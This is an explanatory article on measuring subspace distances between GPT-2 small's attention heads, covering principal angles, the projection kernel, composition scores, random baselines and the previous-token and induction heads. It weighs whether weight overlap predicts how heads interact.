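# Subspace distance between attention heads, and whether it predicts that they interact

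## What attention heads read, write and pass to one another

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Even a small model has more than a hundred heads, and researchers who try to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its parts want to know which heads work together. Every head takes its input from a small set of directions in a large space that all the heads share, and adds its output along another small set. Subspace distance measures how far apart two such sets are, and comparing heads this way is one quick way to guess which ones work together. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute it without running the model on any text.

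### The residual stream

Most later work on attention heads builds on the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position the model holds a vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token. Each layer then reads the stream and adds its own result, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

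GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has $d = 768$ and 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. Each layer also contains an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Researchers name a head by its layer and its place in the layer, counting both from zero, so L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9.

The 768 coordinates have no meaning individually. Rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change the coordinates without changing the model's behavior. The angles between subspaces would stay the same, so it makes sense to compare heads by their subspaces.

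### Four matrices, four subspaces

A head has four weight matrices. In GPT-2 small, the query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each have 64 rows (the head dimension) and 768 columns. The output matrix $W_O$ has 768 rows and 64 columns.

The head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by the first three matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). A softmax over position $i$ and the positions before it turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

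Each of the 64 numbers in a query is the dot product of $x_i$ with one row of $W_Q$. Any part of $x_i$ at right angles to all 64 rows adds nothing to the query, so the query depends only on the part that lies in the space the rows span. This space is the head's read subspace for queries, and it has 64 dimensions if no row is a combination of the others. $W_K$ and $W_V$ have their own read subspaces. Everything the head adds to the stream is a combination of the 64 columns of $W_O$, and those columns span its write subspace.

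The condition on the rows (and on the columns of $W_O$) requires the matrix to have full rank. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, estimated the rank of every attention matrix in GPT-2 small and found the full-rank assumption reasonably well supported.

Each head's 64 dimensions are one twelfth of the stream's 768. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads this small can easily write to separate subspaces and not interact. This is true of any two heads, but it can't be true of all of them at once. The write subspaces of a single layer have 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions in total, enough to fill the stream, and those of the whole model have 9,216. Some heads that don't interact are therefore bound to overlap, so overlap alone is weak evidence of interaction.

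Two products of the four matrices are more convenient than the matrices themselves:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The QK and OV matrices are both 768 × 768, with rank at most 64. Before scaling, the attention score from $i$ to $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, so the QK matrix determines where the head attends. The OV matrix determines what the head copies. A source vector $x_j$ contributes $W_{OV}\,x_j$ multiplied by the attention weight.

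The products also show that the subspaces don't depend on how the model stores its weights. If we multiply $W_K$ by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and $W_Q$ by the inverse transpose of that matrix, $W_{QK}$ stays the same, so the head behaves as before even though its queries and keys contain different numbers. This changes the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ but not the subspaces they span.

### How one head's output enters another

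Take a head in an earlier layer, with matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, and a head in a later layer whose matrices carry a prime. The earlier head adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

$$o_i = W_{OV} \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j.$$

Leave out all other components for the moment. The later head then receives $x_i + o_i$, and its score from $i$ to $j$ expands into four terms:

$$(x_i + o_i)^\top W'_{QK}\,(x_j + o_j) = x_i^\top W'_{QK}\, x_j + o_i^\top W'_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^\top W'_{QK}\, o_j + o_i^\top W'_{QK}\, o_j.$$

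The term $x_i^\top W'_{QK}\, x_j$ would be there without the earlier head. The term $o_i^\top W'_{QK}\, x_j$ has the earlier head's output in the later head's query, which is Q-composition. The term $x_i^\top W'_{QK}\, o_j$ has it in the key, which is K-composition, and $o_i^\top W'_{QK}\, o_j$ has it in both. V-composition occurs when the later head copies $W'_{OV}(x_j + o_j)$ instead of $W'_{OV}\, x_j$. The added term, $W'_{OV}\, o_j$, contains the product $W'_{OV} W_{OV}$.

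Written in terms of the original weight matrices, each kind of composition has a 64 × 64 matrix at its centre, which is the product of the earlier head's output matrix and one of the later head's input matrices.

| Composition | Product of the two heads' matrices | Where they meet | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | $W_{QK}'^{\top}\, W_{OV}$ | $W'_Q W_O$ | OQ |
| K | $W'_{QK}\, W_{OV}$ | $W'_K W_O$ | OK |
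| V | $W'_{OV}\, W_{OV}$ | $W'_V W_O$ | OV |

The matrix $W'_Q W_O$ is zero exactly when the earlier head's write subspace is orthogonal to the later head's read subspace for queries. In that case, the earlier head's output can't directly affect those queries, whatever the text. If the matrix isn't zero, the output can directly affect them, and the strength of the effect depends on the principal angles (the successive smallest angles between the two subspaces) and on how strongly the weights scale the directions that the subspaces share. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues is a normalised size of the full product in the table, so it combines the effects of angle and scale in one number.

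Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues show that a pair of heads linked by V-composition behaves like one extra "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. For example, two heads that each attend one token back would together fetch information from two tokens back.

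Heads in the same layer all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so none can read another's output. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the two heads in each pair can compose in three ways.

The expansion omits layer normalisation and MLPs, which real models contain. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each residual vector before a head reads it. As Elhage and colleagues explain, most of this operation is a fixed transformation that researchers can fold into the weights, leaving a single scaling factor that varies from vector to vector. MLPs are harder to account for because they are not linear. An earlier head can influence a later one through an MLP between them, and none of the products in the table includes that route.

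### Heads with known jobs

A few types of head recur in experiments on composition. One is the previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that earlier token to the current position. In the sequence "A B", the position of B then stores information about A.

An induction head continues sequences that have already occurred. If the text contained "A B" and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes B a more likely prediction. In the simplest version, it finds B by K-composition. A previous-token head first writes information about A at B's position. The key at B then contains that information, which matches the query from the second A.

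Identity heads attend mostly to their own position, so they move little information between tokens. They read the residual stream through the value matrix and write a transformed copy back at the same position.

The other types come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs one narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the indirect object (Mary) a higher probability than the subject (John) 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that does a task largely by itself.

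Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. They write a signal that the name is a repeat and information about where it first appeared.

S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend from the last word of the prompt to the second "John" and read that signal through their values. Their output enters the queries of the name mover heads and makes those heads attend less to "John".

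Name mover heads attend from the last word to the names earlier in the sentence and copy the name they attend to into the prediction. That name is usually Mary because John is suppressed.

The circuit thus contains V-composition, from duplicate-token to S-inhibition heads, and Q-composition, from S-inhibition heads to name movers. It also includes previous-token heads and induction heads, and the induction heads play much the same role as the duplicate-token heads. Because Wang and colleagues established these links by experiment, other researchers can test a measure based on weights alone by checking whether it finds them.

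### What it means for two heads to be related

Researchers call two heads related in at least three senses, and results about one are easy to mistake for results about another.

Same-type pairings compare two heads' queries with each other (QQ), and likewise their keys (KK), values (VV) and outputs (OO). They test whether the heads have similar weights, for example whether their query matrices respond to nearly the same directions or their output matrices write to nearly the same ones. Heads that are similar in this way may well do the same job, but they don't necessarily exchange anything, and two heads in the same layer can't exchange anything even if they are nearly identical.

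A head can also have the capacity to feed a later head, meaning that its write subspace overlaps a subspace the later head reads. The OQ, OK and OV pairings measure this overlap. Like similarity, capacity depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

Interaction between two heads is causal, meaning that changing one head's output changes what the other does on real inputs. Heads can have the capacity to interact without doing so, because the earlier head may seldom write along the directions their subspaces share, or may write at positions the later head doesn't attend to.

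Detecting an interaction requires running the model and intervening on it. The crude method is ablation, which means removing a head's contribution and measuring what changes. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they simply set the head's output to zero, perhaps because later components rely on its average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences had the same structure as the originals but contained three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar but lost the information about which person was which.

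However, a small drop in performance after a head is ablated is poor evidence that the head was contributing nothing. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the difference between the right and wrong names' logits (the raw scores behind the prediction) fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

Path patching is more precise, since it tests one route at a time. To learn whether head $h$ affects the queries of a later head $h'$, Wang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

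1. Run the model on an original sentence and on a version with different names, and store what every head produces in both runs.
2. Run the original again with $h$'s output taken from the altered sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs recompute, and record the query that $h'$ would now form.
3. Run the original once more with that query inserted into $h'$, let everything downstream recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

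Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route from $h$ to $h'$ that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so an effect that path patching detects may have travelled through MLPs rather than along the direct linear route in the table above. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, they also found that the name movers attended more to the first "John".

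*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) made path patching a general formalism for claims about where in a model a behaviour arises. By 2024, when *The Same But Different* compared models across languages, path patching had become the most standard method in the field.

The results of intervening on a running model depend on the task. The experimenter must choose sentences, construct altered versions and pick something to measure, and a pair of heads that shows no effect on IOI sentences may still interact on computer code. Comparisons of weights don't depend on a task, and a computer can make them for all 9,504 pairs without running the model on any text. The question is whether similar weights, or the capacity of one head to feed another, can predict which heads interact when someone intervenes on the running model.

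## Computing the angles and distances between two heads' subspaces

Two lines through the origin form a single angle, but two 64-dimensional subspaces need 64 because they can coincide along some directions and be perpendicular along others. Camille Jordan described these principal angles in 1875. Every common measure of the distance between two subspaces reduces the principal angles to one number.

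### Principal angles

Take two subspaces $S$ and $S'$ of the residual stream, each with $m$ dimensions. To find the first principal angle, search all the unit vectors in $S$ and all the unit vectors in $S'$ for the pair that lies closest together. The angle between those two vectors is $\theta_1$. Then search again, looking only at vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen, and continue until there are $m$ pairs:

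$$\cos\theta_i = \max\; s^\top s' \quad\text{over unit vectors } s \in S,\ s' \in S' \text{ with } s \perp s_1,\dots,s_{i-1} \text{ and } s' \perp s'_1,\dots,s'_{i-1}.$$

The angles lie between 0° and 90° and are listed in increasing order. The vectors $s_i$ and $s'_i$ that attain them are called the principal vectors. *On the efficient numerical computation of covariant Lyapunov vectors* (2025) notes that the angles are unique but the vectors need not be.

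Each principal angle of zero corresponds to a direction that both subspaces contain, so the number of zero angles is the dimension of their intersection. If all the angles are 90°, the subspaces are orthogonal. Two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space meet in a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the usual angle between the planes.

The closest vectors in two subspaces are usually combinations of the weight matrices' columns, as *Covariant Lyapunov vectors* (2012) explains, so measuring the angles between individual columns can't replace the search. Suppose one matrix has columns along the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane, and another has columns along the plane's two diagonals. Every column of the first is 45° from every column of the second, but both matrices span the same plane, so both principal angles are zero.

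### From weight matrices to angles

Nobody has to carry out the search directly. Björck and Golub showed in 1973 that a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), finds all the angles at once. For two heads of GPT-2 small the procedure is as follows:

1. Write each subspace as a 768 × 64 matrix whose columns span it. For a write subspace this is $W_O$ itself. For a read subspace it is the transpose of $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$.
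2. Orthonormalise each matrix, which means replacing its columns with perpendicular columns of length one that span the same subspace. A QR factorisation does this by writing the matrix as $UR$, where $U$ has orthonormal columns and $R$ is a 64 × 64 triangular matrix. Keep $U$ and discard $R$.
3. Multiply the two bases to get the 64 × 64 matrix $M = U^\top U'$.
4. Compute the singular values of $M$, from largest to smallest. They are the cosines of the principal angles, so $\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i$.

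An SVD can replace QR in the second step. It is safer if a weight matrix might lack full rank, because it shows which directions have singular values of practically zero, so the researcher can drop them. The two subspaces may then differ in dimension, but the procedure still works and gives as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions.

Yamagiwa and colleagues spell out why the singular values are cosines. Any unit vector in $S$ has the form $Ug$, where $g$ is a list of 64 coefficients. Because the columns of $U$ are orthonormal, $g$ also has length one. The same holds for $U'g'$ in $S'$, and the cosine between the two vectors is $g^\top M g'$. Now write $M$ as $A\Sigma B^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values on its diagonal. With $\xi = A^\top g$ and $\xi' = B^\top g'$, which are still unit vectors, the cosine becomes

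$$\sum_j \sigma_j\, \xi_j\, \xi'_j .$$

This sum can't exceed $\sigma_1$, and it reaches $\sigma_1$ when $\xi$ and $\xi'$ both put all their weight on the first coordinate. For the second angle, the vectors must be perpendicular to the first pair, so the first coordinates of $\xi$ and $\xi'$ must be zero. The largest remaining value is $\sigma_2$, and the later angles follow in the same way. The principal vectors are the columns of $UA$ and $U'B$, so the calculation also gives the directions in the residual stream along which the two heads' subspaces are closest.

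This procedure can't recover very small angles, because cosines hardly change near 0° and a computer rounds them. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025), a physics thesis, typically found the cosines of all angles below about $10^{-8}$ radians to be equal in double precision. With the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning, the limit is roughly 0.02°. Björck and Golub computed sines instead. The matrix $U' - UM$ contains the part of the second basis that lies outside the first subspace, and its singular values are the sines of the principal angles. Sines, however, hardly change near 90°, so Knyazev and Argentati later combined the two calculations to take each angle from the more accurate one. The Python library SciPy includes their method. A measure that uses only squared cosines doesn't need this correction, because an angle too small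 to detect has a negligible effect on the squared cosine.

### An example by hand

Let the first plane in three-dimensional space be horizontal, with basis vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Let the second be spanned by the columns of a matrix, $(2,0,0)$ and $(3,2,2\sqrt3)$.

To orthonormalise the second matrix, shorten its first column to $(1,0,0)$. Then subtract from the second column the part that points along the first, which leaves $(0,2,2\sqrt3)$. This vector has length 4, so dividing by 4 gives $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The product of the two bases is

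$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are 1 and ½, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°. The planes share one line and meet at 60°.

Without orthonormalisation, the product of the first basis with the raw matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its singular values are 4 and 1. No angle has a cosine of 4. The value 1 looks like a legitimate cosine but would suggest an angle of 0° where the true second angle is 60°. The error comes entirely from the lengths of the two columns and the angle between them, neither of which has any effect on the plane they span.

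### Coordinates inside a head

This error matters for attention heads because the lengths and angles of a matrix's columns are partly arbitrary. Multiplying $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $\Lambda$ can change those lengths and angles, but the resulting head is equivalent. Training settles on one of these equivalent versions.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a general test. They use "group action" to mean a family of transformations that change how a representation is written down without changing what counts as the same representation. The family should include every transformation that, because of the model's architecture, has no effect on the model's outputs. If a measurement gives different results for two sets of weights that compute the same function, it describes a property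 of the weights, not of the function.

Measurements made inside a head's own 64-number space tend to fail the test. For example, Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosine similarity between them. It could discard different tokens in two equivalent versions of a model. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. These embeddings restrict $\Lambda$, but Yao and colleagues show that each pair of coordinates can still be rescaled separately, which is enough to change the cosines.

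The same problem affects a published measure of the angles between heads. Fokoué (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, treats each head as a statistical estimator and argues that a layer benefits when its heads' errors are uncorrelated. To measure this, Fokoué multiplies the key matrices of two heads, which in the notation used here gives the cross-Gram matrix

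$$G = \frac{W_K\, W_K'^{\top}}{64},$$

and takes its singular values to be the cosines of the principal angles. There is no orthonormalisation step. Yao and colleagues object that changing the internal coordinates of the two heads turns $G$ into $B^\top G B'$, where $B$ and $B'$ can be any invertible matrices, and this generally changes the singular values.

If we triple one head's key matrix and divide its query matrix by three, the model behaves exactly as before, but every singular value of $G$ triples. Dividing $G$ by the sizes of the two matrices would correct for a uniform change like this one, but it wouldn't help if $\Lambda$ stretched some coordinates more than others. Even with orthonormal bases, the division by 64 would give two identical subspaces singular values of 1/64, which correspond to angles of about 89°. Fokoué's Head Diversity Index, which should be 0 when all the heads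 are identical, would be 0.98.

The matrix $G$ is zero exactly when the two key subspaces are orthogonal, regardless of the heads' internal coordinates. But using $G$ to measure how far the subspaces are from orthogonal requires orthonormal bases.

Orthonormal bases remove this problem, because a different $\Lambda$ can only rotate or reflect the basis $U$ within the same subspace. This multiplies $M$ by an orthogonal matrix, which does not change its singular values. Yao and colleagues therefore contrast the cross-Gram measure with the comparison by Yamagiwa and colleagues, which uses subspaces of the residual stream and passes the test. Stretching the residual stream unevenly changes the angles, although rotating it does not.

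One could reply to Yao and colleagues that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about that model whatever the alternatives. They accept this, but ask for evidence that the geometry recurs across training runs before anyone generalises from it. This defence is unnecessary for principal angles, at least with regard to coordinates inside a head.

Orthonormalisation discards the matrix $R$, which contains the head's arbitrary internal coordinates but also information about how strongly the head responds to each direction. Without $R$, a direction that the head barely reads counts as much as one that dominates its queries.

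### From 64 angles to one number

To rank thousands of pairs of heads, a researcher needs a single number for each pair. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, state that any distance between subspaces of the same dimension must be a function of the principal angles if it stays the same when the whole space rotates. The researcher therefore only has to choose how to combine the angles.

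Yamagiwa and colleagues use the projection kernel (PK), which Hamm and Lee had brought into machine learning in 2008. It is the sum of the squared cosines:

$$\mathrm{PK}(S,S') = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(PP').$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $P = UU^\top$ is the matrix that projects the residual stream onto $S$. The second form needs no SVD. Once the bases are orthonormal, squaring each of the 4,096 entries of $M$ and adding the results gives the answer.

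PK measures similarity, so larger values mean more overlap. It ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to $m$ for identical ones, and the order of the two subspaces doesn't matter. If both subspaces are spanned by vectors from one orthonormal set, PK is the number of those vectors they share. In other cases it adds up partial overlaps. For the two planes in the example above, it is $1 + \tfrac14 = 1.25$.

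If an earlier head wrote with equal strength in all 64 directions of its write subspace, PK/64 would be the average share of its squared output length that falls inside the later head's read subspace. Real heads don't write evenly, so the actual share can be much larger or smaller.

The distances come from geometry on the Grassmannian, the space whose points are the subspaces of a given dimension. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path between two subspaces in this space. Along that path, each principal vector of the first subspace turns steadily towards the corresponding principal vector of the second. The chordal distance is the straight-line distance between the two projection matrices, divided by $\sqrt2$, and it equals $\sqrt{m-\mathrm{PK}}$. The Procrustes distance is the smallest distance between an orthonormal basis of one subspace and an orthonormal basis of the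 other.

Some other distances use only the largest angle. Others, including the Binet–Cauchy and Fubini–Study distances, use the product of the cosines. The table gives the formulas from Ye and Lim and values for three cases, with angles in radians.

| Measure | Formula | Two planes at 0° and 60° | 16 angles of 0°, 48 of 90° | 64 angles of 60° | Value for orthogonal 64-dimensional subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
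| PK (a similarity) | $\sum\cos^2\theta_i$ | 1.25 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Geodesic | $\sqrt{\sum\theta_i^2}$ | 1.047 | 10.88 | 8.38 | 12.57 |
| Chordal | $\sqrt{\sum\sin^2\theta_i}$ | 0.866 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 8 |
| Procrustes | $2\sqrt{\sum\sin^2(\theta_i/2)}$ | 1 | 9.80 | 8 | 11.31 |
| Largest angle | $\theta_m$ | 1.047 | 1.571 | 1.047 | 1.571 |
| Binet–Cauchy | $\sqrt{1-\prod\cos^2\theta_i}$ | 0.866 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
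| Fubini–Study | $\arccos\prod\cos\theta_i$ | 1.047 | 1.571 | 1.571 | 1.571 |

The names of these distances vary between authors, so comparing published numbers requires checking the formulas. *Grassmannian Learning* (2018) uses "chordal" for a distance between bases and "projection distance" for one between projection matrices, while Ye and Lim's "projection distance" is the sine of the largest angle. Some authors call $\sin\theta_1$, the sine of the smallest angle, the "spectral distance". *Asymmetric Metrics on the Full Grassmannian of Subspaces of Different Dimensions* (2022) points out that this is not a true distance, because it is zero for any two subspaces that share a direction.

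### Where the measures disagree

For the two planes, the geodesic, largest-angle and Fubini–Study distances are all 1.047, and the chordal and Binet–Cauchy distances are both 0.866. The distances within each group match because they differ only in how they combine the angles, and only one of the two angles is nonzero. With 64 angles, the measures give different values.

In the table's second case, two subspaces share 16 directions exactly and are perpendicular in the other 48. In its third case, every principal angle is 60°, so the subspaces share no direction. PK is 16 in both cases, so the chordal distance is also the same, but the geodesic distance is 10.9 in the second case and 8.4 in the third. PK and geodesic distance can even rank two pairs in opposite orders. If the subspaces in the second case shared 17 directions instead of 16, they would be closer than those in the third case by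 PK, but still further apart by geodesic distance.

For heads, the two cases would be quite different. With 16 shared directions, a signal that the earlier head writes along one of them reaches the later head's read subspace intact, while a signal along any of the other 48 principal directions doesn't reach it at all. With all the angles at 60°, everything the earlier head writes arrives at half its length. PK is the same in both cases, so for a pair of particular interest it makes sense to look at the whole list of angles.

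The largest-angle and product-based distances have a worse problem. *Asymmetric Geometry of Total Grassmannians* (2023) classifies distances partly by how they combine the angles, and for heads this determines whether a distance is useful. If two heads shared 63 of their 64 directions and the last was perpendicular, the largest angle would be 90°, the same as for heads that share nothing. Among 64 angles, at least one is likely to be close to 90°. For two random subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the largest angle is nearly always within half a degree of 90°.

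Multiplying the cosines is worse, since a product of many numbers below one is tiny. If PK is 32, which is half its maximum, the average squared cosine is ½. The product of 64 numbers with that average is at most $(1/2)^{64}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-20}$. The Binet–Cauchy distance then differs from 1 by less than double precision can represent. The same is true of any pair whose PK is below about 35, so nearly all such pairs would have a distance of 1. The Fubini–Study distance stays near 90° in the same way.

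A related measure, the Martin distance, avoids this problem by taking the logarithm of the product, but it becomes infinite if any angle is 90°. *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) proves that the Binet–Cauchy, Fubini–Study and Martin distances all behave like the chordal distance when two subspaces nearly coincide, but the subspaces of two attention heads rarely do.

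That leaves PK and the distances that add up contributions from all the angles. PK and the chordal distance always rank pairs identically, but differences between pairs are easier to see in PK. Doubling PK from 5.33 to 10.67 lowers the chordal distance only from 7.66 to 7.30.

### What to expect by chance

A PK of 5 or 10 is hard to interpret without knowing what PK to expect from unrelated subspaces. The usual reference is the random baseline, the PK between two subspaces drawn uniformly at random. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive its mean and variance.

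Rotating both subspaces together doesn't change PK, so the first subspace can be the one spanned by the first $m$ coordinate axes. The second is then spanned by the first $m$ columns of a random orthogonal $d \times d$ matrix $R$ (unrelated to the triangular matrix of the QR factorisation). The product of the two bases is the top-left $m \times m$ block of $R$, so PK is the sum of the squared entries of that block:

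$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}R_{ij}^2 .$$

Each column of $R$ has length 1, so the squares of its $d$ entries sum to 1. By symmetry, each square has mean $1/d$. PK is the sum of the squares of the block's $m^2$ entries, so its mean is $m^2/d$. For GPT-2 small, this is $64^2/768 = 5.33$.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compare this to placing red balls in 64 of 768 boxes at random and then doing the same with blue balls. On average, 5.33 boxes would contain both colours.

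The variance takes more work because the entries of $R$ are not independent. If one entry in a column is large, the others have to be small. The calculation needs the average of $R_{ij}^2 R_{i'j'}^2$ for every two positions in the block, and there are three cases:

- The two positions are the same, which happens $m^2$ times. For a random unit vector, the average fourth power of an entry is $\dfrac{3}{d(d+2)}$.
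- The positions are different but share a row or a column, which happens $2m^2(m-1)$ times. The average is $\dfrac{1}{d(d+2)}$.
- They share neither, which happens $m^2(m-1)^2$ times. The average is $\dfrac{d+1}{(d-1)\,d\,(d+2)}$.

The last value follows from the one before it. Fix an entry $R_{ij}$ and pick a different column. The squared entries of that column add up to 1, so the averages of their products with $R_{ij}^2$ add up to $1/d$. The entry in the same row as $R_{ij}$ contributes the earlier value to this sum. The other $d-1$ averages are equal, so each is the remainder divided by $d-1$.

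Adding up the three cases and subtracting the square of the mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{PK}) = \frac{2m^2(d-m)^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)} .$$

For GPT-2 small the variance is about 0.0117 and the standard deviation about 0.11. Treating the entries as independent would give a slightly larger standard deviation, 0.12. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew 100,000 random pairs and found that a normal distribution with the exact mean and variance fitted the results well.

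In the ball experiment, the number of boxes with both colours would typically vary by about 2 from one trial to the next. PK varies only about a twentieth as much because it adds up thousands of small partial overlaps, while the ball count adds up a few complete ones.

### Random subspaces are not nearly orthogonal

The smallest principal angle between two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream is close to 56°, even though two random vectors in that space are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular.

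The difference comes from the search in the definition. The first principal angle belongs to the best match among all combinations of 64 directions on one side and 64 on the other, and with that much freedom a fairly good match always exists. Random matrix theory shows how good. The entries of $M$ behave roughly like independent random numbers with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{768}$, and the largest singular value of such a matrix is about $(\sqrt{64}+\sqrt{64})/\sqrt{768} = 0.577$. Allowing for the dependence between the entries reduces this to

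$$\cos\theta_1 \approx 2\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{d}\left(1-\tfrac{m}{d}\right)} = 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}\cdot\tfrac{11}{12}} = 0.553,$$

which corresponds to 56.4°. The formula is exact only in the limit of large matrices, and at GPT-2 small's size the typical smallest angle is about one degree larger.

The 64 angles between random subspaces therefore range from the high fifties to almost 90°. Their average squared cosine is 1/12, which corresponds to an angle of 73°. So if two heads' closest directions are 65° apart, they are further apart than the closest directions of two random subspaces would be, even though 65° might look like partial alignment.

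### Trained heads and the random baseline

The standard deviation is 0.11, so a PK of 5.7 is more than three standard deviations above the mean. That is statistically significant by the usual standards, but it would raise the average share of the earlier head's output that falls in the later head's read subspace only from 8.3% to 8.9%.

Trained heads exceed the baseline by far more than this, even heads in the same layer, which can't interact. *Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) compared the query subspaces of such heads, using PK divided by 64 and averaged over all pairs. The expected value for random subspaces in GPT-2 small is 0.083, and a randomly initialised copy of the model matched it. The trained model was above the baseline in all 12 layers and averaged 0.188, equivalent to a PK of about 12. That is more than 60 standard deviations above the mean for a random pair. In Llama-3.2-1B,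 the average was 0.100 against an expected 0.031.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model learns the overlap, since the untrained model showed no excess. The overlap can't be evidence that one of these heads feeds another, because heads in the same layer never receive each other's output.

Yamagiwa and colleagues paired each of an earlier head's four matrices with each of a later head's four, and measured how far each pairing's distribution of PK values departs from the distribution for random subspaces. The departure was large for the OQ, OK and OV pairings, where the earlier head's output could enter the later head. It was also large for same-type pairings and for queries paired with keys. The pairing of the earlier head's value matrix with the later head's output matrix was closest to the random baseline. This pairing isn't a route between the two heads, because the later head doesn't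 read through its output matrix, but its values were still noticeably more spread out than those for random subspaces.

Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution about significance tests that use the random baseline, and recommend developing a baseline from the observed weights. Until such a baseline exists, ranking a pair's PK among all pairs compared in the same way is more informative. An OK value, for example, would be ranked against the OK values of the model's other pairs.

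## Previous-token and induction heads in a two-layer model

Weight-based measures of composition come from a single case, in which a previous-token head supplies information to an induction head. Elhage and colleagues described it in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. A first-layer head in this model can influence a second-layer head only directly through the residual stream, because there is no MLP or third head between them. Subspace overlap should therefore be most likely to predict interaction in a model like this.

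### How the previous-token head feeds the induction head

Suppose the text is "red fox and red", with one token per word and a special start token in front. A model that detects the repetition should predict "fox" next.

In the first layer, the previous-token head at "fox" attends to "red" and adds $W_{OV}\,x_{\text{red}}$ to the stream. The position of "fox" now holds $x_{\text{fox}} + W_{OV}\,x_{\text{red}}$. If we leave out what other heads have added, the score that the induction head at the final "red" gives to the position of "fox" is

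$$x_{\text{red}}^\top W'_{QK}\,x_{\text{fox}} + x_{\text{red}}^\top W'_{QK} W_{OV}\,x_{\text{red}}.$$

The last term, the K-composition, is large if the matrix $W'_{QK}W_{OV}$ gives a high score to a token paired with itself. At the position of "and", the corresponding term pairs "red" with "fox", so the score is lower. The induction head therefore attends to "fox", and its own OV matrix copies that token into the prediction.

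A one-layer model has no such mechanism and can copy an earlier token only to places where its learned statistics make that token plausible. An induction head doesn't need statistics about which words follow which. Elhage and colleagues showed this by running their model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that came next in the earlier copy. When the current token hasn't occurred before, these heads attend to the start token and do almost nothing.

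### The composition score

To find out which heads were connected in this way, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score (CS) for every pair of a first-layer and a second-layer head. For K-composition it is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\|W'_{QK}\,W_{OV}\|_F}{\|W'_{QK}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}\|_F}.$$

The scores for Q- and V-composition have the same form but use the corresponding matrix products. Each score lies between 0 and 1. Doubling either matrix does not change the score, because it is divided by the norms of both.

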